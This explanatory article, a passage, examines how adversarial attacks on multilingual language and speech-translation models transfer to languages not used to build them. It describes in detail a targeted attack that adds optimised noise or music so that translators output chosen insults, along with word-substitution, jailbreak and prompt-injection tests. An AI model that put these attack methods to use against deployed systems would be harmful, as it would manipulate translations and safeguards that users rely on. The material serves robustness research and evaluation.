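# Evaluating how adversarial attacks on multilingual language models generalise across languages

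## Languages held out of an attack and what they test

A multilingual language model is a single model that reads or writes many languages. An adversarial attack on it is an input, or a piece of training data, deliberately built to make the model produce an output its developers or users do not want. People usually build attacks using one language or a handful, while the model may serve dozens. Researchers therefore test a finished attack in languages that were not used to build it, and compare its success rate there with its rate in the original languages. Developers need this comparison because a weakness found in English may or may not exist in Swahili. The comparison also bears on the theoretical question of how far a model uses the same internal mechanisms for different languages.

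### One model for many languages

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, give the usual reason for building multilingual models, which is that one model scales better than a collection of single-language ones. The drawback is that the languages have to share the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) explains that the same parameters have to serve every language in a decoder-only model, the kind behind most chatbots, which writes text by predicting one token after another.

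One benefit of sharing is cross-lingual transfer, in which a skill the model learns in one language appears in others. Tan and Joty (2021), in *Code-Mixing on Sesame Street*, note that the first large multilingual models could be trained on a task in English alone and then do it in other languages, even ones that share no script or vocabulary with English.

According to *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025), a study of poisoned training data, multilingual models place words of similar meaning from different languages close together in their embedding space, where the model represents text as lists of numbers. An attack that acts on one region of that space might therefore affect every language with words there.

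Languages share only some of a multilingual model's parameters. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) points out that the rest stay specific to a language, so adding languages can use up a small model's capacity and hurt transfer. This is the curse in the title, though large models may show little of it. Tan and Joty looked for the separation between languages directly. They trained XLM-R, a text model covering 100 languages, on a task in English and projected its sentence representations onto a plane. Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu each formed a separate cluster. Evidently, a model can transfer well between languages and still represent them partly separately.

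### What it means to optimise an attack

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes an adversarial example as an input that resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's output to suit the attacker. Finding one is an optimisation problem. The attacker writes down an objective, a quantity that measures how close the attack is to working, sets a limit on how far the input may drift from the original, and searches for the input that scores best. Tan and Joty's objective, lightly rewritten, is a simple specimen:

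x′ = arg max L(y, M(c)), over all candidates c in X

Here X is the set of allowed variations on an original sentence, M is the model, y is the correct answer, and the loss L grows as the model's output moves away from y. The attacker keeps the variation with the largest loss. This attack is untargeted because the attacker accepts any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an output t in advance and keeps the variation c that minimises L(t, M(c)).

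The search method depends on the attacker's access to the model and on whether the input is text, images or audio. An attacker with full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel or sound sample would change the loss. A black-box attacker sees only the model's responses. Text is harder to search because a word cannot change by a small amount. Roth and colleagues describe the common workaround, a loop that changes individual tokens, checks the objective after each change, and stops when the model makes an error or the attempts run out.

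A language is an attack language, or seen language, if the attacker used it to build the attack by computing the loss on it, writing the prompt in it, or planting poisoned training data in it. An unseen, or held-out, language is one the attacker did not use at all in building the attack.

Whether an attack is targeted matters a good deal when it is tested on unseen languages. An untargeted attack can succeed by damaging an image so badly that the model cannot recognise what it shows, which leads to a bad caption in French as well as in English. A targeted attack has to make the model produce a particular message, so if the same message appears in a language that was not used to optimise the attack, damage alone is a poor explanation.

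NIST, like most of the security literature, uses "transferability" for attacks crafted on one model and then used against another, but in cross-language work the model usually stays the same and the language changes.

### Native, translated and held-out attacks

A paper that reports how an attack fares "across languages" may have done any of three quite different things.

One approach is to attack every language natively, running the whole attack afresh in each. Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, did this for up to 70 languages, of which 29 were low-resource (with little text available for training), 33 medium and 8 high. Lent started from TextFooler, a 2020 attack for English that ranks the words of a sentence by how much a classifier's prediction depends on them, then swaps the important ones for near-synonyms until the predicted label flips. Many of TextFooler's supporting tools do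 not exist for smaller languages, so Lent drew the synonyms from FastText, a set of word vectors that covers 157 languages, and dropped the checks on grammar and sentence meaning. As targets, Lent trained more than 3,000 topic classifiers from both single-language and multilingual models. An attack succeeded if it flipped a label that the classifier had predicted correctly.

The table gives success rates in per cent on one of the two test sets, SIB200, whose sentences come from Wikimedia sites. It covers the 45 languages that all the compared models were trained on. The right-hand columns give results for a cruder attack, which machine-translates each sentence into Zulu and back.

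| Model | Substitution, low-resource | Substitution, medium | Substitution, high | Round trip, low-resource | Round trip, medium | Round trip, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish 5MB (one language each) | 84 | 90 | 77 | 37 | 36 | 33 |
| mBERT (101 languages) | 57 | 50 | 45 | 34 | 23 | 14 |
| XLM-R large (100 languages) | 39 | 34 | 26 | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Glot500 (511 languages) | 42 | 45 | 33 | 14 | 14 | 11 |

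Against XLM-R large, word substitution succeeded 1.5 times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The other test set, of Bible verses, showed no such trend (the figures were 58, 64 and 58), and the comparison covers only eight low-resource languages and seven high-resource ones. The evidence for a gap between the two attacks is stronger. Lent reads that gap as a warning that evaluations built on machine translation may underestimate the danger. Proficient speakers of eight languages checked 80 of the altered sentences and judged that 94 per cent still deserved their original label, though only 36 per cent were both fluent and grammatical.

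Lent's experiment does not test attacks built in one language on another, so it cannot show whether attacks generalise. It does measure how well attacks work in the language they were built in, which a cross-language test needs as a baseline. For example, a 20 per cent success rate in Bengali for an attack built in English would be impressive if an attack built in Bengali succeeded 25 per cent of the time, but weak if it succeeded 80 per cent of the time.

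Translating a finished attack takes less work, and Lent notes that multilingual security research relies heavily on it. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) translated attack texts that an automated search had found in English into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. About three-quarters became less effective, especially the strongest ones, while some of the weak ones became more effective. Part of this may be regression to the mean, because the texts that ranked highest in English did so partly by luck, which would not carry over to their translations.

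Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, used translation on a larger scale, for a network of government AI safety institutes. They translated English test prompts into nine other languages and ran them on two openly available models. Of these prompts, 251 were attempts at jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own safety rules) or at planting rogue instructions. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in the other languages, within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results, and were weakest against jailbreaking. Vij and colleagues caution that literal translation is not enough. For instance, leaving an English name in a translated prompt turns it into mixed-language text and makes the test less effective.

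Their caution applies to any test that uses translated prompts, because a translated prompt is a new text. If the prompt fails in Telugu, the cause may be the attack, the translator's choices, or a model that did not follow the request in the first place.

In the remaining design, the attacker optimises an attack in some languages and then runs it unchanged in languages that the optimisation did not use. Sound and images suit this design because the altered file needs no translation. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) altered recordings using some output languages and then tested them in others. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same scheme to images.

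A test in several languages is a held-out test only if at least one of them was left out of the attack's training. Roth and colleagues built an attack generator, a model that rewrites a review or tweet so that a classifier mislabels it. They trained it on English, French, German and Spanish, plus Arabic for tweets, and tested it in the same languages. It performed worse in Arabic. If they had left Arabic out of the training, the drop would have looked like a failure to generalise, but the generator had trained on Arabic, so there must be another cause. Roth and colleagues suspect Arabic's different structure and the limited Arabic data used to train the underlying models.

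### The analogy with held-out data

It is standard practice in machine learning to keep some data out of training and test the model on it, because a model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on new ones. Holding out languages applies the same test to an attack. The languages used to develop the attack are its training set, and the unseen languages are its test set. An attack that depends on English spelling or word order should do badly in Korean, while one that acts on a meaning the model represents in the same way for both languages should do better.

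The analogy with held-out test examples is imperfect because a held-out language is new to the attack but usually not to the model, which has been trained on text in that language, sometimes a great deal of it. The test therefore measures how well the attack transfers through what the model has already learned. If the model has learned little of the language, a low success rate may reflect that rather than a weakness in the attack. Languages are also not much like random draws from a pool, as test examples ideally are. An attack built in Spanish presumably transfers more easily to Italian than to Thai, and an experiment with two held-out languages has, in a sense, only two test examples.

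The term "unseen" is easy to misread because papers use it differently. Lent calls a language unseen when the model was never trained on it, as with Amharic and mBERT. Tan and Joty use the term for languages absent from the training data for the task. In Liu and colleagues' work and similar research on cross-language attacks, it means languages not used to develop the attack.

### Two studies from 2021

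Researchers have been attacking multilingual models since at least 2021. The models then were tiny by present standards and their scores are outdated, but the results of two early studies were hard to interpret for reasons that still apply.

Tan and Joty built code-mixed attacks, which replace words or phrases in an English sentence with equivalents from other languages, as multilingual speakers do in conversation. They searched for the mixture that raised the model's loss most. They tested the attacks on XNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The stronger attack cut the accuracy of XLM-R large from 79.85 per cent to 8.18. Random mixing lowered it only to 75.04, so nearly all of the stronger attack's effect came from the search.

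Tan and Joty also ran an early held-out test of a defence. They trained the smaller XLM-R base on code-mixed sentences, then attacked it with words from Filipino and Indonesian, which were not in that training data. Accuracy under attack was 38.16 per cent, against 24.83 for a model trained only on English, a gain of about 13 points. For Hindi and Urdu, which were in the training data, the gain was 19 points. Much of the protection therefore carried over to the new languages. But a model trained on ordinary translations, without code-mixing, also gained 8 points, so only about 5 of the 13 are due to the code-mixing.

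Rosenthal, Bornea and Sil (2021), in *Are Multilingual BERT models robust?*, attacked question answering, where a model reads a passage and picks out the words that answer a question. They inserted a false statement into the passage and varied its language separately from that of the passage and that of the question, across seven languages. Their model was mBERT, trained on English questions only. Without an attack it scored 52.1 on average (an F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale to 100). With the most damaging type of statement, the results depended heavily on language:

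| Language of the false statement | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 29.5 |
| Same as the passage | 24.8 |
| German | 23.2 |
| English | 17.2 |
| Same as the question | 7.5 |

A false English sentence in a Hindi passage misled mBERT more than a false Hindi sentence would have been expected to, even though any human reader would notice the change of language. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the model gave priority to English and to the language of the question. An evaluator who had tried only English statements would have seen one attack work in seven languages, and might well have concluded that it worked through meaning shared by all seven. A preference for English, perhaps left over from the model's English-only task training, would produce the same result.

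When an attack succeeds in a language it was not built for, the success may also have other explanations. The attack may have damaged the input beyond use in any language, or the model may fairly often give the unwanted output in the test language without any attack. These possibilities can make it unclear what the success shows about the attack and what it shows about the model.

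## A speech translation attack tested on seen and unseen languages

Liu and colleagues ran a targeted attack on speech translation, adding noise to recordings of speech until a translation model produced an insult they had chosen. They optimised the noise for between one and four output languages, which they labelled Seen, then tested the same files on output languages they had left out, which they labelled Unseen.

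### How the models choose an output language

Liu and colleagues studied Seamless, a family of speech translation models from Meta, and Canary, from NVIDIA. Both turn speech into translated text with a single network, whereas older systems passed a speech recogniser's output to a separate text translator. An encoder converts the recording into a sequence of feature vectors, and a decoder produces the translation one token at a time, picking the most probable token at each step given the features and the tokens so far. Any spoken output comes from a later stage that depends on the text decoding, so Liu and colleagues aimed their attack at the text.

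The user sets the output language with a special token. *When Translators Refuse to Translate* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team's study of a different attack, describes how this works in Seamless. The decoder's sequence opens with a start marker and then a token for the output language, and both influence every word that follows. These tokens have a strong influence, but words in the source language can still score well above average. When Seamless translated English speech into French, the correct French word had an average raw score of 15.1, compared with 7.4 for the equivalent English word and 1.1 for the average vocabulary entry. Wu and colleagues used this weakness to make Seamless repeat a speaker's words in the original language instead of translating them.

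The language token acts only on the decoder, so an altered recording produces the same encoder features whether the user asks for French or Mandarin. To test the attack on a held-out language, the evaluator only has to change the language token and run the same file again.

A seen language in this study is an output language that Liu and colleagues used in the optimisation. The carrier language, which is spoken in the recording, does not affect whether a language counts as seen. If a Spanish recording carries noise optimised for English output, Spanish still counts as unseen.

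Liu and colleagues justify this focus on output languages with a preliminary test that natively attacked every pairing of six carrier and six output languages. They conclude that success depends on the output language and hardly at all on the carrier. Their counts do not really support this. At the lowest noise level, totals range from 25 to 43 successes out of 60 across carrier languages, and from 30 to 42 across output languages. Spanish recordings were the hardest to attack, as they were for Wu and colleagues. Each carrier language had only two recordings, so the cause may be the recordings rather than the languages. The main experiments use the same recordings for every output language, so the comparison between output languages is still fair.

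### The objective

The attack is white-box. Lightly rewritten, the loss is:

L(δ) = Σ_l Σ_m CE( TD( SE(x + δ), z_<m ), t_l[m] )

Here x is the original recording and δ is the noise added to it. SE is the speech encoder, which produces the features, and TD is the text decoder, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoder's inputs are the features and z_<m, the tokens before position m, which include the token for output language l. t_l is the target sentence translated into language l, and t_l[m] is its m-th token.

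CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the target token. It is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.7 if it is 0.5, and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. The inner sum runs over the tokens of the target sentence, and the outer sum runs over the attack languages. The attacker adjusts δ to minimise the total.

The outer sum has one term for each attack language and none for held-out languages. When English is the only attack language, any noise δ that makes the English sentence probable satisfies the objective. With four attack languages, a single δ must make four different token sequences probable, each under its own language token.

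A squashing function keeps the amplitude of the noise below a limit, ε, and a filter restricts the noise to frequencies between 1 and 4 kilohertz. The optimisation stops when the output in every attack language matches its target, or after a maximum number of steps.

Listeners would probably notice the noise at ε = 0.1, the level Liu and colleagues use most, although they call it imperceptible. On PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, the altered recordings scored about 1.4 at that level and about 2.3 at ε = 0.01. Twenty listeners also rated the recordings, and most of the noise at ε = 0.1 did not stop them from understanding the speech.

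### The test design

The main experiment used Seamless Large and six output languages, chosen because every version of Seamless supports them: English, Mandarin, German, French, Italian and Spanish. There were four attack sets, each adding one language to the last:

- English
- English and Mandarin
- English, Mandarin and German
- English, Mandarin, German and French

Italian and Spanish are unseen in all four, which makes them the easiest languages to follow as the attack set grows.

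The five target sentences are rude remarks that might cause trouble in a meeting or in video subtitles, such as "Are you insane?" and "Don't waste my time anymore." The carriers are twelve recordings, from two speakers in each of the six languages. Five targets and twelve recordings give 60 cases for every combination of attack set and output language. These cases are not independent, because if one target translates awkwardly into Italian, it affects all twelve cases that use it.

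### Scoring the meaning of a translation

Researchers usually grade speech recognition by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words against a reference text. Liu and colleagues rejected this measure because a translator can phrase the same message in many ways. "Shame on you" and "you should be ashamed of yourself" have few words in common, so the error rate would be high even though the meaning is nearly the same.

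They used two measures of semantic success instead. Embedding similarity comes from a version of the language model BERT that turns each sentence into a vector, and it is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The entailment score comes from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Liu and colleagues give these examples:

| Target sentence | Compared with | Embedding similarity | Entailment |
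|---|---|---|---|
| Shame on you. | Have you no shame? | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Shame on you. | The bus is running late today. | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| You make me sick. | You revolt me. | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| You make me sick. | We need to buy more coffee. | 0.09 | 0.01 |

They had GPT-4 write six paraphrases of each target and scored each paraphrase against the original. To count as a success on a given measure, an attack needed only to match the lowest of the six scores on that measure.

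Liu and colleagues do not say whether an output must pass both thresholds or only one. They also do not explain how they scored outputs in languages other than English, although their example paraphrases are in English. A few averages for French and Mandarin output are exactly 1.0000, so they probably compared each output with the target in the same language or machine-translated it into English first. Either method could shift the success rate in one language relative to another. In the first, thresholds from English paraphrases may be too strict or too lenient for a language such as Italian. In the second, the machine translator may tidy up a garbled sentence.

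They also do not describe checking which language the output was in. Noise optimised to produce English words might still produce them when the user has asked for Spanish. The attack by Wu and colleagues shows that Seamless can ignore its language token, which is why they ran a language classifier on the outputs. Without such a check, a measure of meaning could count an English sentence as a success in Spanish.

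### Results on Seamless

The table gives the number of successes out of 60 at ε = 0.1. An asterisk marks an unseen language.

| Attack languages | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 19* | 27* | 30* | 14* | 22* |
| English, Mandarin | 58 | 59 | 37* | 39* | 34* | 35* |
| English, Mandarin, German | 58 | 56 | 58 | 53* | 49* | 51* |
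| English, Mandarin, German, French | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53* | 55* |

The English-only attack nearly always worked in English and worked about a quarter to a half of the time in other languages. An attack using four languages succeeded almost as often in the two unseen languages as in the seen ones. It succeeded more often in Spanish than a native attack did, which worked in 46 cases.

Damage to the recordings cannot easily explain these results, because modest noise leaves most of the meaning in place unless an attacker optimises it to produce a different meaning. Wu and colleagues tested another version, Seamless M4T v2, with an untargeted attack that was limited to an amplitude of 0.01 and stopped as soon as the first token changed. The wording of the translations changed, but their average similarity to the originals stayed at about 0.70, and most remained understandable. Liu and colleagues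 attacked the same version under the same limit but optimised for a whole sentence, and they got their English message in 25 of 60 cases.

Liu and colleagues do not report how often unaltered recordings, or recordings with random noise, would pass the thresholds. They made random noise of the same strength, but only to compare how it sounded. The rate for unaltered recordings is presumably close to zero, given how low unrelated sentences score in their examples.

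More noise was a poor substitute for more languages. These are the successes out of 60 in the two languages that were always unseen, at three noise limits:

| Attack languages | Italian, ε = 0.01 | Italian, 0.1 | Italian, 0.5 | Spanish, ε = 0.01 | Spanish, 0.1 | Spanish, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15 | 14 | 17 | 20 | 22 | 22 |
| English, Mandarin | 17 | 34 | 43 | 24 | 35 | 50 |
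| English, Mandarin, German | 22 | 49 | 53 | 33 | 51 | 54 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 37 | 53 | 56 | 42 | 55 | 55 |

For the English-only attack, raising the noise limit fiftyfold increased the number of successes in English from 32 to 59 but added only two in Italian and two in Spanish. Mandarin, German and French gained from louder noise, but hardly at all beyond a limit of 0.1. This suggests that distortion alone did not cause the successes, since the loudest noise would then be expected to transfer best to other languages.

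The success counts overstate how well the English-only attack worked. In German it succeeded in 27 of 60 cases, but the average entailment score across all 60 was 0.12. The successes therefore averaged at most about 0.27, well below the 0.42 for "You revolt me", so many of them must have been fairly loose versions of the target. The four-language attack also did better on this measure, averaging 0.75 in Italian and 0.68 in Spanish, against 0.15 in each for the English-only attack.

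Adding French raised the high Italian and Spanish figures by only four cases each, although French is closely related to both languages. Adding Mandarin, which is related to neither, had already raised Italian by 20 and Spanish by 13, and German then added 15 and 16. French came last, when there was little room left for improvement, so its small contribution does not prove that relatedness is unimportant. An experiment that added the languages in a different order could settle whether relatedness matters.

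The stopping rule may also have helped the larger attack sets. An English-only optimisation can end as soon as the English output is right, while a four-language one continues until all four outputs are right or the steps run out. The four-language noise was therefore probably optimised for longer, which might explain why the English score rose from 52 to 58 when the attack targeted all four languages. A fair control would run the English-only attack for the same number of steps.

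### Canary and adversarial music

Canary supports only English, French, German and Spanish, so Liu and colleagues started with English and added French, then German, then Spanish to the attack set. They tested each combination of attack set and language on ten cases. At ε = 0.1, the English-only attack succeeded 4 times in English, 4 in French, 6 in German and 3 in Spanish. With English, French and German in the attack set, it succeeded 8 to 10 times in each of those languages but only 5 times in Spanish. After they added Spanish, it succeeded in all 10 Spanish cases.

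With the same three attack languages, the attack on Canary succeeded in Spanish 6 times out of 10 at each of the other two noise limits. On Seamless, an attack with three languages succeeded in Spanish 51 times out of 60. The attack may transfer less well on Canary, but each model was tested with a different set of three attack languages, and the samples are very small.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the speech recording with music. They had noticed that speech translation models output definite sentences when given pure music, and they used a music generator to control which sentence came out. The generator is a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into audio. They optimised the starting noise and the parts of the generator that handle chords and beat until the resulting music translated as the target sentence. They added five targets to the original five, for ten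 cases per cell.

| Attack on Seamless Large | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, English only | 9 | 6* | 6* | 7* | 7* | 4* |
| Music, English, Mandarin, German, French | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9* | 10* |

The direction is the same as before, but ten cases are too few for fine comparisons. An attack with a true success rate of 50 per cent would succeed in seven or more of ten cases about one time in six. On Canary, the English-only music succeeded 7 times in English, 7 times in unseen Spanish and 9 times in unseen German.

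English-only music seems to transfer better than English-only noise, possibly because music contains no spoken sentence for the attack to override. The baseline rate is also a bigger concern for music, because models already produce sentences from harmless music and Liu and colleagues do not report how often those sentences would pass as one of the targets.

They then played the music through a loudspeaker to a microphone and a phone 50 centimetres away. The attack succeeded about half the time, from 25 to 47 out of 60 depending on the model, device and language. They do not make clear which output languages they used to optimise this music, so the figures are evidence of a practical threat but not of transfer between languages.

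### The "semantic centre"

Liu and colleagues explain the effect of extra languages with a picture of the model's internal space, in which the target sentence has a slightly different position in each language, around a shared centre that represents its meaning. Noise optimised for English ends up near the English position, which may be some distance from the Italian one. Noise optimised for several languages has to work for all of them, so it ends up nearer the centre and therefore closer to the positions of languages not used in the optimisation.

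This is plausible because all output languages draw on the same encoder features. An attacker who needs only English can exploit any quirk that makes the decoder produce the right English words under the English token. Such a quirk is less likely to work under four language tokens with four vocabularies, whereas features that resemble those of a person saying the target sentence would work under all of them.

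This picture is still an interpretation of success rates, because Liu and colleagues did not measure where the altered features lay or whether they moved towards a centre as the attack set grew. Part of the improvement may come from a more general effect, since almost anything optimised on varied examples generalises better than something optimised on uniform ones.

Wu and colleagues saw this happen without a change of language. They trained a single one-second sound that an attacker can add to the end of any recording to stop Seamless from translating it. When they trained it on English talks from one dataset, it worked on 79 per cent of other recordings from that dataset but on only 5 to 13 per cent from three other English datasets. When they trained it on all four datasets, it worked on 73 to 90 per cent of recordings from each. Using four languages may help Liu and colleagues' attack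 partly for the same reason, whether or not the model has a semantic centre.

### Changing the target sentence

If some wordings lie closer to the centre than others, the attacker should do better by choosing those. To find them, Liu and colleagues used Seamless's own text translation to translate each target repeatedly from one language to another, and kept the version that came up most often. They call this Target Cycle Optimization. It changed "Are you insane?" to "Are you crazy?", "Shame on you" to "You should be ashamed", and "You make me sick" to "You made me sick". The other two targets did not change, which left only three sentences for the comparison.

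Both meaning scores rose at all three noise limits, and the gain was largest in Italian and Spanish, two unseen languages. The same procedure also improved the music attack.

This fits the idea of a semantic centre, but the procedure changes the target as well as the attack. "You should be ashamed" may be a more ordinary sentence than "Shame on you", with a more predictable translation into Italian. The noise could then score higher without transferring any better between languages. "You made me sick" is also not quite the same message, since it could refer to physical illness. To separate the two effects, one could attack with both the old and the new wording and score all the outputs against the same reference meaning.

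Italian and Spanish may also not be fully unseen. The new wording survives translation through several languages. If Italian and Spanish were among them, the attacker used them to choose the target, even though neither appears in the loss. A strict held-out test would exclude them from the translation cycle too.

### Defences and later work

Liu and colleagues tested simple audio processing as a defence against the English-only attack, with English output. The attack succeeded in 52 of 60 cases without processing, 45 with added noise, 35 with a low-pass filter, 27 with MP3 compression, 21 with resampling and 12 with 8-bit quantisation, which stores each sound sample more coarsely. The processing did not restore the original translation, whose similarity to the output rose only from 0.03 under attack to 0.14 after quantisation. In most cases, then, the user would get a wrong translation without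 the insult. Liu and colleagues did not repeat these tests in unseen languages, so it is unknown whether processing weakens transfer more than it weakens the attack itself.

Wu and colleagues had more success with a diffusion model that cleans the audio before translation. Only 15 per cent of their altered recordings still worked as attacks after cleaning. But cleaning a clip of about seven seconds took 39 seconds on average, while translating it took one.

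Later studies of speech attacks have examined other kinds of transfer. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)*, asked whether training on altered text can protect a model against altered speech. Their attack changes the grammatical endings of words to imitate the mistakes of non-native speakers, and is meant only to make the translation worse. They first trained the model to represent a spoken word and its written form in nearly the same way, then replaced some spoken words with wrongly inflected written ones during further training. This raised the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, by more than 3 points on average on the altered speech. They tested English into German, Catalan and Arabic, and French into English, but did not hold out a language.

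*TransferBreaker* (2026) studies attacks built on a public speech recognition model and then used against versions that others have fine-tuned for a particular language. On Arabic, such an attack raised one fine-tuned model's word error rate from 24.7 to 110 per cent (the rate can exceed 100 because extra words count as errors). The paper's defence had the lowest error rates under attack across several languages, including Polish, Portuguese and Arabic.

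## Calculating and reading the seen–unseen gap

The seen–unseen gap is an attack's average success rate in the languages its builder used, minus its average success rate in the languages the builder left out:

G = (1/|S|) Σ_{l∈S} r_l − (1/|U|) Σ_{l∈U} r_l

Here S is the set of seen languages, U is the set of unseen ones, |S| and |U| are the numbers of languages in each, and r_l is the success rate in language l. Liu and colleagues report counts of successes, not gaps, but the gap can be calculated from their results on Seamless at a noise limit of 0.1. For example, when English was the only attack language, the attack succeeded in 52 of 60 cases in English and 112 of 300 in the other five languages. The table gives the rates in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

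| Attack languages | Seen | Unseen | Gap | Italian and Spanish only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.7 | 37.3 | 49.3 | 30.0 |
| English, Mandarin | 97.5 | 60.4 | 37.1 | 57.5 |
| English, Mandarin, German | 95.6 | 85.0 | 10.6 | 83.3 |
| English, Mandarin, German, French | 95.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 90.0 |

Taken at face value, three extra attack languages close nine-tenths of the gap.

### What can move the gap

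The figures in the unseen column average different sets of languages, because every language that joins the attack set leaves the unseen group. The top figure averages five languages and the bottom one averages only Italian and Spanish. If those two happened to be easy to attack, the unseen rate would rise even if extra attack languages had no effect. The last column therefore tracks Italian and Spanish through all four rows. Their average starts lower than the unseen average and ends at the same value, so the upward trend remains and is a little steeper than the raw figures suggest. The seen group also changes between rows. When English is the only seen language counted and Italian and Spanish are the only unseen ones, the gap falls from 56.7 points to 39.2, 13.3 and then 6.7.

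The gap can also change when the attack's success in the unseen languages stays almost the same. When Liu and colleagues raised the noise limit for the English-only attack from 0.01 to 0.1, the gap between English and Italian widened from 28 points to 63 because the attack succeeded more often in English. Successes in Italian barely changed, from 15 to 14.

Canary is a more awkward case. At the same limit of 0.1, unseen success on Canary was 43.3, 40.0 and 50.0 per cent with one, two and three attack languages, while seen success climbed from 40.0 to 75.0 to 93.3. The gap therefore went from −3.3 points to 35.0 and then 43.3. Anyone who looked only at gaps would conclude that extra languages made the attack generalise better on Seamless and much worse on Canary. Yet in Spanish, the one language that stayed unseen in all three conditions, successes on Canary crept up from 3 to 4 to 5 out of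 ten. (Negative gaps are not always a quirk of small samples, since some jailbreak prompts written in English work better in other languages.)

The gap also depends on the number of attempts, because chatbots usually give a different answer each time. If an attack succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in K independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose p is 50 per cent in the seen language and 10 per cent in the unseen one. The same attack then has a gap of 40 percentage points with one try, 35 with ten, and half a point with fifty.

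Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that repeated attempts can produce a high success rate without any jailbreak. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to the chatbot Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each at a highly random setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 per cent of the prompts. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, which also took the best of about 50 attempts, the strongest method scored 88 per cent on the same model. A seen–unseen gap is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator allowed the same number of attempts in every language.

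For these reasons, a report should give both success rates alongside the gap. The four-language attack on Seamless has a gap of 6.7 points at a noise limit of 0.01, similar to the 5.0 points at a limit of 0.1. But its success rate on unseen languages is 65.8 per cent at the lower limit and 90.0 per cent at the higher one, so the practical threat is quite different.

### Comparison with native attacks

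Some languages may be harder to attack than others whatever the attacker does, and a plain gap mixes that difficulty with failure to transfer. Native attacks help to separate the two. Summing Liu and colleagues' preliminary test over the carrier languages gives 60 native cases per output language, which can stand beside the transferred attacks:

| Successes out of 60, ε = 0.1 | English | Mandarin | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
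|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native attack | 52 | 54 | 41 | 57 | 55 | 46 |
| English-only attack | 52 | 19 | 27 | 30 | 14 | 22 |
| English-only ÷ native | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Four-language attack | 58 | 57 | 56 | 57 | 53 | 55 |
| Four-language ÷ native | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

The English-only attack succeeded more often in French than in German. But German was the hardest of the six languages to attack directly, and the English-only attack transferred better to German when compared with the success of native attacks in each language. Italian looks worse by that measure. Native attacks nearly always worked there, so the 14 successes reflect poor transfer rather than a difficult language.

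The four-language attack outperformed the native one in Spanish, so a native attack is a useful comparison but not an upper bound. This result depends on how success is defined, because the average embedding similarity between output and target was 0.74 for the four-language attack and about 0.80 for the native one. In Italian, the two attacks had almost equal success counts, 53 and 55, but their average similarities were 0.70 and 0.88.

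An attack can succeed more often than another yet have a lower average similarity, because the success threshold counts a loose paraphrase the same as a perfect match. The native attack kept adjusting the noise until the output matched the target sentence exactly or the steps ran out, so it probably tended to produce either the exact sentence or something quite different. If all 46 of its Spanish successes had a similarity of 1, they alone would contribute 0.77 to the average. Even if the four-language attack's five failures scored zero, its 55 successes averaged only about 0.81, so many of them must have been paraphrases.

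A stricter threshold might well reverse the ranking. The right threshold depends on the purpose of the test. A paraphrased insult is still an insult to the person reading the subtitles, but an evaluator who wants to know how precisely the attack controls the model should distinguish a paraphrase from the exact target. Liu and colleagues plotted the full distribution of both similarity scores for Spanish. Plotting them for every test language, next to the native attack, would show how much each result depends on the threshold.

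### Testing for a floor

In Italian, the English-only attack had 14 to 17 successes out of 60 at every noise limit, although louder noise made it much stronger in English. Louder noise also strengthened native attacks in Italian, which had 30, 55 and 54 successes at limits of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

One explanation is that a few combinations of recording and target transfer easily, and the rest do not transfer at any noise level. The other is a floor, where some share of outputs pass the similarity thresholds whether or not the attack has worked. Clean recordings would probably almost never pass this way, but noisy ones may pass more often. A model that cannot make out the speech might fall back on short conversational sentences, and some of those could pass as a loose version of "Are you insane?"

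Some evidence counts against a pure floor. The average similarity of the Italian outputs to the target rose with the noise limit, from 0.23 to 0.31 to 0.39, so the outputs were changing in a way that the success count did not reflect. In Mandarin, the English-only attack succeeded only 10 times at the lowest limit, so a floor common to all languages could not be much above 17 per cent. However, the thresholds may be looser in some languages than in others.

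Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that shows why this matters. If α is the true success rate, the rate an evaluator should expect to measure is:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

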